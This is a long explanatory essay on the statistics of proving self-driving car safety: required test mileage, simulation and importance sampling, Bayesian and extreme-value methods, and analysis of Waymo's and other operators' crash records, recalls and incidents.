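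In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) objects that a fleet of 100 cars is arbitrarily small. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is correct, but a fleet that large would already be in everyday use, so the people around it would be part of the test. In a message that Jones quotes, the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini concedes that the calculation assumes the car and the roads don't change, which is normally wrong. He still finds it useful because a company with too few miles even under these ideal assumptions is certainly claiming too much.

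Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, also criticises the estimates of billions of miles, because they rest on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Using an exact method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes, Young finds that millions of miles are enough in California, the United States as a whole and China. Sweden would need 1.9 billion, because human drivers there cause so few fatal crashes. However, the approximation explains little of the disagreement. Kalra and Paddock's 5 billion miles would include about 43 deaths, which is enough for a bell curve to work well. The estimates differ mainly because Young's fleets hardly ever kill anyone, and proving such a large improvement over human drivers takes much less driving than proving the 20 per cent improvement in Kalra and Paddock's estimate. Kalra and Paddock's figure for a fleet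 with no deaths is also in the millions.

### The older limits

Engineers met the same problem earlier with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so a tester would have to wait more than a million years to see one failure with a single copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

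Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what a tester can conclude from a clean record alone. If the tester starts with no idea of the failure rate, then after *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a thousand hours of testing without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another thousand hours without one, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of running another million. Anyone who claims after such a test that the system will run a million hours without failure must have believed this almost as strongly beforehand.

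Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less, because the frequent faults appear first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a worse fault.

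Combining two systems that check each other doesn't remove the need for testing. Butler and Finelli imagine separately written programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably still show no joint failure, and a tester who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the rate of joint failure a thousandfold.

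### Making rare events common

Simulated miles are much cheaper than real ones. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo had by then driven more than 20 million miles on roads and simulated more than 10 billion. But if simulated traffic is as uneventful as real traffic, nearly all of the simulated miles are uninformative. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulator and then corrects for the extra frequency.

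Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a course of events *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. Let *C*(*x*) be 1 if *x* ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. Then

collision rate = Σ *P*(*x*) × *C*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *C*(*x*)

The tester draws events with probabilities *q* instead of their real-world probabilities *P*, and counts each collision as *P*/*q* of a collision. On average, this gives the true collision rate, provided that every sequence of events that can end in a collision can occur in the test.

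Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 1 of every 1,000 fast passes of the parked van, and the car hits one in ten of them, so the collision rate is 1 in 10,000. The tester has to simulate about a million ordinary passes to see 100 collisions, which gives a standard error of about 10 per cent. If a pedestrian instead steps out in half of the simulated passes, 2,000 passes produce about 1,000 pedestrians and 100 collisions. Each collision then counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a collision. The estimate is 0.2 collisions in 2,000 passes, or 1 in 10,000, with about the same precision from 500 times fewer passes.

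The method can go wrong if the tester makes the wrong events frequent. Suppose a cyclist also rides out from behind the van in 1 of every 20,000 passes and the car always hits them, so the true rate is 1.5 in 10,000. The tester is focused on pedestrians and uses a test that happens to make the cyclist ten times rarer than in real traffic. In 99 out of 100 tests of 2,000 passes, no cyclist appears and the estimate is about 1 in 10,000. In the other test, one cyclist counts as ten collisions and the estimate rises to about 51 in 10,000. The average over many tests is right, but a tester who runs only one will probably get an estimate that looks precise but is too low.

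The share of listed scenarios that a car fails isn't a crash rate. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator, points out that the frequencies of predefined scenarios don't match those in natural driving. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) proposes accounting for how often each scenario occurs on the road. A regulator would set a tolerable rate of harm for each type of scenario and level of severity, and the tester would estimate how often a typical vehicle meets that scenario. Suppose a car passes ten vans an hour and a pedestrian steps out from behind one in 1,000, or about once in 100 hours. If the limit is one serious injury per 10 million hours from this scenario, the car may seriously injure at most 1 in 100,000 of the people who step out. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes 300,000 simulated pedestrians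 without a serious injury. A computer can simulate that many, but the result covers only the scenarios on the list.

### Traffic that learns to be dangerous

In heavy traffic, a tester can't easily work out by hand which vehicle should do something dangerous, and when. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to make these choices. The simulated vehicles normally drive as recorded human drivers do, but at selected moments one of them makes a hostile move, such as cutting in, with a probability the network has learned. The training rewards the network for making the estimated crash rate more precise.

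Most traffic is too uneventful to learn from, so Feng and colleagues trained their network only on moments with a nearby danger. In one comparison, this excluded 99.3 per cent of the time steps. The network learned nothing useful when it was trained on all the data.

On a simulated two-lane motorway, each test covered 400 metres. Estimating the crash rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million tests with ordinary simulated traffic, which corresponds to about 30 crashes. With the learned traffic, it took 91,000 tests on average, about 2,100 times fewer. At a simulated German roundabout, the number of tests fell from 8.9 million to 3,760. In other experiments, the method was up to 100,000 times faster.

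Feng and colleagues also found that training could fail in the same way as the van test with the missing cyclist. When the network learned only from the traffic it was currently generating, crashes became more frequent, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes another safeguard, which mixes some natural behaviour into the hostile vehicle's choices in case the software has misjudged which moves are dangerous. If half of the van passes came from natural traffic, no collision would count as more than two. This would limit how much one collision could change the estimate, but 2,000 passes would still usually not include the cyclist.

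Some scenario generators are designed only to find crashes. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes one that learned from records of human crashes. In 1,000 simulated runs, it raised collision rates from 1.7–4.5 per cent to 7.9–20 per cent. This helps engineers find faults quickly, but without the weights they can't convert those percentages into a risk per mile.

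### Is the simulator right?

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased because on average they equal the results of the ordinary simulation. The estimates can still be wrong if that simulation doesn't match the road. If pedestrians step out from behind the van in 1 of every 200 passes, but the simulation assumes 1 in 1,000, the true collision rate is five times the estimate, and more simulated passes will only make the wrong figure more precise. The designers of ACAS X could draw on more than 100,000 recorded aircraft encounters, but recordings of people stepping out from behind vans are scarce.

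*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that its simulated traffic reproduces realistic crash rates and a realistic mix of crash types. This is good evidence that the simulated drivers make common mistakes about as often as real ones. It is weaker evidence about rare crashes, since a simulator can match the overall crash rate even if one rare kind of crash happens a tenth as often as it does in real traffic. It also doesn't show how people behave around a driverless car.

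Perception is even harder to simulate. Feng and colleagues tested a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks. The other vehicles existed only in the computer, so the tests couldn't reveal a failure to detect a real one. Such tests would also have missed the perception fault behind the Tempe crash.

Engineers also need simulation to interpret some real driving. If a checker brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that engineers then have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and that the result depends on the model and may not be definitive. Simulator errors can therefore distort even a count of failures on real roads.

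### From near misses to collisions

Near misses are much more common than collisions, and a designer can try to extrapolate from them. Extreme-value theory provides a curve for doing so. For many random quantities, the amounts *y* by which they exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > *y*) = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ). A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a finite value.

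Suppose the time to collision drops below 2 seconds in 100 of 5,000 clean passes, by an average of 0.3 seconds. In a collision, it drops the full 2 seconds, to zero. The table shows the estimated collision rate for three distribution shapes that fit this average.

| ξ | Estimated collision rate per pass |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2.5 in 100,000 |
| 0.2 | 15 in 100,000 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data can hardly rule out any of the three. The near misses add information, but the estimated risk still ranges from zero to more than the true rate of 10 in 100,000.

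The extrapolation also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of the near misses. This is plausible for a car that tends to follow others too closely. It is wrong for a car that normally gives pedestrians plenty of room but fails to detect one in 100,000, because that fault doesn't show up in its near misses. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) proposes adding data by simulating how recorded near misses could have turned into crashes. This makes the estimate less noisy, but any error in the simulated crashes carries over into it.

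### A guarantee without a curve

Conformal prediction assumes nothing about the shape of the tail. Take a car that forecasts where pedestrians will be in one second. The designer records the errors of *n* past forecasts and uses the largest as the safety margin. If the next forecast comes from the same conditions, each of the *n* + 1 errors is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that the next error exceeds the margin is therefore at most

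1 / (*n* + 1)

A one-in-a-million guarantee needs at least 999,999 recorded errors. With fewer, the designer can get that guarantee only by making the margin infinite.

Even with 999,999 recorded errors, conformal prediction guarantees a failure rate of at most one in a million forecasts only as an average over all the records the designer might have collected. There is a 37 per cent chance that the margin from a particular record fails more often than that. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 3 million errors, the same number the 3/*n* rule gives. Conformal prediction therefore needs as much data as counting failures does, although it avoids a guess about the tail.

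A car that makes ten forecasts a second collects a million in 28 hours, but these don't count as a million separate cases. They come from far fewer encounters, and two forecasts made a tenth of a second apart tend to have the same error. The guarantee also applies only to the average across forecasts, so the car could satisfy it even if all its worst errors happened near schools. The guarantee no longer holds once the weather, the city or the software changes.

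### Adding miles to earlier evidence

Nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it. Engineers have tested its parts, and it may have a simple backup system that they can check thoroughly. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with clean miles, but it normally requires a probability for every possible death rate, and few people could justify a complete list. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version of Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only a probability θ that the death rate is at or below some target ε. The method then finds the distribution that fits this statement and gives the least confidence in the claim. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the death rate is below *p* is at least

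θe^(−ε*n*) / [θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*)]

The formula places all the remaining doubt just above *p*, where clean miles do least to remove it.

Zhao and colleagues set *p* at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent sure that the car meets the target ε needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95 per cent confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 10 per cent sure needs 476 million, far more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

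Most of the final confidence comes from the assessor's starting belief. Being 90 per cent sure means odds of 9 to 1, and 95 per cent means 19 to 1, so the 69 million miles only have to roughly double the odds. An assessor who began at 95 per cent would need no miles. Littlewood and Strigini show how hard it is to justify such a belief from a developer's past success. By the rule of succession, reaching 90 per cent takes eight earlier products without a failure, and someone would first have to show that each of those met an equally strict target.

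The method requires many more miles once a few deaths have occurred. To claim a death rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, the assessor who started with 90 per cent confidence needs 79 billion miles, whereas Kalra and Paddock's method requires 5 billion. The assessor's only stated belief is that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and 43 deaths are strong evidence against that unless the fleet has driven an enormous distance.

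Zhao and colleagues warn that the distribution that is most pessimistic about the death rate can be too optimistic about other quantities, such as the expected number of failures. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, therefore work out a separate worst case for the chance that software will run without failure in future. Their 2026 paper shows that crude records can also lead to too much confidence, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. They describe an invented log of 50,000 decisions by a checker, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log listed only four failures, an assessor wouldn't know how many were missed dangers.

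### New software, new city

Miles driven without a death are evidence about the software that drove them and the roads it drove on. Zhao and colleagues consider an update to software that has driven 69 million miles without a death. They calculate how many more such miles an assessor needs to claim, again with 95 per cent confidence, that the updated car is no worse than human drivers.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one | Further miles without a death |
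|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor has a 1 per cent doubt that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the new version needs 19 million miles of driving, which would take Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars about ten months. If the doubt is 20 per cent, the new version needs more driving than the old one did. This happens because the assessor states only a belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, with no direct belief that it meets the target, and miles driven by the old version can't remove the doubt about whether the update made the car more dangerous.

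The same calculation applies when the car moves to another city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which the software stays the same but the season changes. Adverse conditions make up 14 per cent of winter scenarios and 9 per cent of summer ones, so the assessor is 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it doesn't address the 10 per cent chance that summer is more dangerous. A move from summer to winter would be harder to justify, since the assessor would expect conditions to get worse.

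### Dangers that nobody has listed

All these methods measure risk from events that the tester has recorded, simulated or at least imagined. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that it is unreasonable to expect designers to assess every risk before deployment. Designers can still estimate how often new kinds of danger will appear.

The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited its basic idea to Alan Turing. Take a log of dangerous events, sorted into kinds, and imagine that each event in turn was the last to happen. It would have been a surprise only if no other event in the log was of the same kind. So the chance that the next event is of a new kind is roughly

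number of kinds seen exactly once / number of events

Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles and logged 300 dangerous events of 40 kinds, 12 of which occurred only once. Those 12 one-off events out of 300 imply about a 4 per cent chance that the next event will be of a new kind, which works out to one such event about every 830,000 miles. Human drivers cause about one death every 92 million miles. At the current rate, the fleet would meet about 110 new kinds of event over that distance. If more than one in 110 were fatal, these events alone would make the fleet deadlier than human drivers. Engineers can't determine the fatal share from the log, because the kinds not yet seen may be worse than those seen so far.

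The estimate also depends on how finely engineers sort the events. If they group all fallen objects on the road together, a mattress doesn't count as a new kind of event once the fleet has encountered a ladder. Engineers also can't count events that nobody notices. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian and narrowly misses them by luck, the event may never be logged.

Many kinds of danger can remain even when surprises are rare. For example, 10,000 kinds that each occur once in 10 billion miles would together produce one surprise per million miles. After 100 million miles, engineers would have seen and fixed about 100 of them, and the rate would have dropped by only 1 per cent. If ten kinds that each occur once in 10 million miles produced the surprises instead, the starting rate would be the same, but engineers would have fixed nearly all of them by then. They can tell these cases apart by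 watching whether the rate falls as they fix things, but this takes most of the 100 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that some uncertainty will remain when self-driving cars go into service, and recommend pilot programmes and rules that change as evidence comes in. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a method that allows a fleet to drive a little further as its clean record grows. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a fleet that has driven a million miles without a serious failure about a 1 per cent chance of one in the next 10,000 miles. These chances add up even if the company reviews the results after each 10,000-mile stage, and the fleet has an even chance of at least one serious failure by the time it doubles its mileage.

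## What does the record on public roads show about severe crashes?

Testing before release leaves a car's rate of severe crashes uncertain, so the best evidence comes from cars already in service. In the United States, only Waymo publishes enough driverless mileage to measure that rate. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

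### Three serious crashes

Waymo reports 0.01 crashes per million miles that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers. Its percentages imply three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Human benchmark per million miles | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes |
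|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.39 | 32.6 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10.1 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 0 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.21 | 58 | 3 |

Three crashes is a small count, but it is far below 58. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 per cent.

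Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and mileage statistics for the counties it serves, covering only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes the same way. US crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes instead would nearly halve the human rate and make the comparison unfair.

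Waymo then weights the human crash rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human rate by about 47 per cent, because human drivers leave an estimated 32 per cent of those crashes unreported. The benchmark for serious crashes has no such correction, so it slightly favours the human drivers. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage statistics are annual averages.

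### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, checked the comparison by another method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Its researchers used the crash reports that companies had to send to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Many described trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. After removing duplicates, events off public roads and crashes with the automation switched off, the researchers had 736 crashes. They read each description and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of the crashes to the police.

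Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver, over about 50 million miles.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The overall reduction is 68 per cent, with a range of 60 to 75 per cent. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than the human drivers did, but weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there changes the reduction only to 67 per cent. The Austin figure is based on two crashes and is consistent with anything from a large improvement to a rate more than three times the human one. In San Francisco, the reduction ranges from 4 to 58 per cent. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the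 small difference in San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable.

Waymo's own figures show San Francisco as one of its best cities, with 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Most of the disagreement comes from the crash rate used for human drivers. The table shows their injury crashes per million miles, first as Teoh and colleagues measured them, then with Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

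| Area | IIHS | IIHS, corrected | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The two benchmarks agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Waymo's benchmark is more relevant if its weighting is accurate. The difference matters a great deal because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers. If the benchmark for serious crashes there were also 3.6 times too high, the expected total would fall to about 34, and Waymo's three would still be 91 per cent fewer.

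### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on present traffic. About 30 per cent of US road deaths involve a drunk driver. As a rough estimate, if the same share applied to the expected serious crashes, removing them would leave about 41 expected crashes, and Waymo's reduction would be 93 per cent.

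Another is that nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Of the empty cars' crashes, 81 per cent damaged only property, compared with 55 per cent for occupied cars. Waymo points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an inflated airbag are also 82 per cent rarer than the benchmark. Empty cars therefore explain some, but not most, of the reduction in injuries.

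The count of three serious crashes also depends on police reports, because Waymo includes a crash only if a report confirms a death or an incapacitating injury. If Waymo can't get the report, it marks the crash as "unknown". At least five crashes may qualify, based on companies' own crash reports and the news. Teoh and colleagues list two by the end of 2024, and two people died in crashes in 2025. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Counting all five would give a reduction of 91 per cent, with the low end of the range at about 80.

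Pooling the miles hides differences between software releases. Suppose a new release drove 10 million of these miles and had serious crashes as often as human drivers. It would add about two crashes to Waymo's three, and the fleet would still appear 91 per cent safer than human drivers.

These figures don't support Koopman and Widen's worry that automated cars might shift risk onto people outside them. Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians where it expected 93, and 9 that injured cyclists where it expected 65. The improvement is smallest in rear-end collisions. Waymo had 88 that caused injuries, against 169 expected, and they make up almost half of its injury crashes. Usually the other driver runs into the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or an inflated airbag from August 2025 to March 2026, and in 48 of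 them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

### Two fatal crashes

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. News reports describe two fatal crashes involving its driverless cars before July 2026. In San Francisco in January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph (153 km/h) hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, according to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian. Another car then ran over the motorcyclist and drove off, according to Boing Boing (2025). There are unlikely to be many more fatal crashes, because Waymo's count of three serious crashes includes any deaths that police reports have confirmed.

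The right human figure for comparison is the number of vehicles in fatal crashes, because the Waymo count includes crashes in which another driver caused the death. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 such vehicles in 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six human-driven vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

| | Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Compared with human drivers |
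|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, expected | 6.0 | 1 |
| Waymo, observed | 2 | 0.33 |
| Waymo, bottom of the 95% range | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Waymo, top of the 95% range | 7.2 | 1.21 |

The best estimate puts Waymo's fatal crash rate at a third of the human rate, but the range extends from 96 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes over the same distance about 6 per cent of the time. The record shows that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on city streets, but there isn't yet enough evidence to conclude that they have fewer fatal ones.

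Human drivers on Waymo's routes might have had even fewer than six fatal crashes, because fatal crashes are rarer on slow roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes.

The 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes probably doesn't apply to deaths. If it did, the chance of two or more fatal crashes in this distance would be only about 4 per cent. An autonomous car can avoid causing a collision by driving carefully, but it can do little about a Tesla approaching from behind at 95 mph.

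The record shows no fatal crashes started by a Waymo, which by the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles. This is barely below the rate for human drivers, who start about 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles if each crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average and one of them is to blame.

A third death followed in August 2026, when a car in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him against a Waymo (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). With that crash included, Waymo would have to reach about 400 million miles without a fourth death before the range excluded the human rate. At its early 2026 pace of about 17 million miles a month, it would reach that total around February 2027.

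### When stopping is the wrong fallback

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of US state road-safety offices, argued in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by millions of miles of data, not by a single incident. That is right for estimating a crash rate, but individual incidents are still useful for finding wrong assumptions in a design. Several have concerned what a car should do once it has stopped.

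In October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Pulling over after a collision normally protects everyone from passing traffic, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month.

Staying still after a collision can also be the wrong response. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale got out of a Waymo moving at 35 mph. The car braked, ran over the teenager's foot at 4 mph, and stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted the car. The foot wasn't broken. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after seeing what happened to Cruise. Rules to pull over or to stay put are both unsafe unless the car can tell whether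 somebody is trapped.

A stopped car can also endanger others without touching them. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres). Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison leaves out this crash because it excludes freeways and crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. It also leaves out delays to rescuers. DeLatte (2026), in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, describes an officer who had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way after a fatal gas explosion.

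A Waymo's safety margin was sufficient in a Dallas crash in August 2026, although the pedestrian died. The Waymo was travelling at 24 mph when it detected him about 150 feet (46 metres) ahead, on the far side of the road, and it began to slow in case he crossed. An SUV then hit him and threw him about 30 feet into the Waymo's lane. By then the Waymo had slowed to 5 mph, which left it with about 4 per cent of its original kinetic energy, and it stopped at once and stayed there (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*).

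### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, in circumstances much like those of the parked van. She got out of the last car in a queue and ran into the road between two stopped vehicles. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the Waymo's speed as 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone. A 15 mph zone had ended 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The girl had minor injuries.

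According to TechYes, Waymo says that its car braked to 6 mph before the impact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car's quicker reaction cut the impact energy by more than four fifths compared with the human driver. But the 14 mph estimate comes from Waymo's own model, and it assumes a driver "in the same situation", which presumably means one already travelling at 17 mph. It doesn't show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed beside a queue of parents dropping off children.

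The Waymo might have avoided hitting her if it had been going slightly slower. In the distance a car takes to brake from 17 to 6 mph, it could stop completely from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph, by braking equally hard. If the Waymo had kept to 15 mph for another 40 feet and braked equally hard from the same place, it would have stopped before reaching her, ignoring how far she would have moved in the extra time. It slowed by 11 mph, or about 18 km/h, which is just under the 20 km/h reduction that the EU requires in its test with a hidden pedestrian, although the pedestrian in that test walks.

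The car reacted and braked properly, so the doubtful assumption is the one about speed. NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove with appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time. The NTSB's preliminary account, from March 2026, includes no cause and no mention of a software change.

### The same fault in every car

Between December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo issued three recalls for faults in its driving software that had passed its release criteria.

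| Recall | What the cars did | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Stopped for a bus, then set off while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out | New software for all affected cars |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Slowed for deep water on faster roads, but didn't always stop | Stricter weather limits and new maps, while it worked on a permanent fix |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | Drove into closed freeway work zones at speed | Suspended freeway driving |

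NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the school-bus fault and mentions features meant to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles. These features are useful around an ambulance, but a car must wait for a school bus with its stop arm out.

Waymo recalled 3,791 cars after one of its robotaxis entered a flooded Texas road with a 40 mph limit, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). The car slowed but didn't stop, as we would expect if the software treated deep water as a reason for caution rather than as a limit. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, but deep water can make a road impassable at any speed.

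The construction-zone recall covered 3,871 cars, according to NHTSA, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes: some cars didn't recognise the construction zone, and some wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A system that ranks its rules in strict order can produce the second fault if its designers rank two hazards wrongly.

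These faults hardly affect the published crash rates. A car that illegally passes a school bus counts only if it hits somebody, and the comparison excludes freeway driving. The recalls also show that shared software lets a company restrict or repair thousands of cars without waiting for their owners to visit a garage.

The clearest case of a whole fleet failing at once occurred in Wuhan, China, in April 2026. Robotaxis run by Apollo Go appeared to shut down across the city, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Stopping in the lane may be a reasonable fallback for one faulty car, but a designer who assesses only that case misses the danger of many cars stopping at once.

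### Other operators

Apollo Go reported more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data to compare with that mileage. In the United States, companies must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo's competitors don't volunteer their mileage. Tesla also redacts the descriptions of its crashes. It reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, but without mileage or descriptions, these counts are weak evidence about its safety.

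The IIHS data do allow a limited comparison with Cruise, based on the kinds of crash each company had.

| Driverless crashes serious enough to report to police, 2021–2024 | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 41 | 64 |
| On roads with a limit of 25 mph or less | 88% | 48% |
| One vehicle hit the side of another at a right angle | 29% | 17% |
| The robotaxi was, or may have been, the main contributor | 22% | 16% |

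Cruise's cars look somewhat worse in the last two rows, but the last row compares only nine crashes with ten, and Cruise drove mostly in San Francisco. Without Cruise's mileage, Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate whether its cars crashed more often than Waymo's or than human drivers. They recommend that NHTSA require every company to report its mileage by month and location, separating driverless miles from supervised ones.
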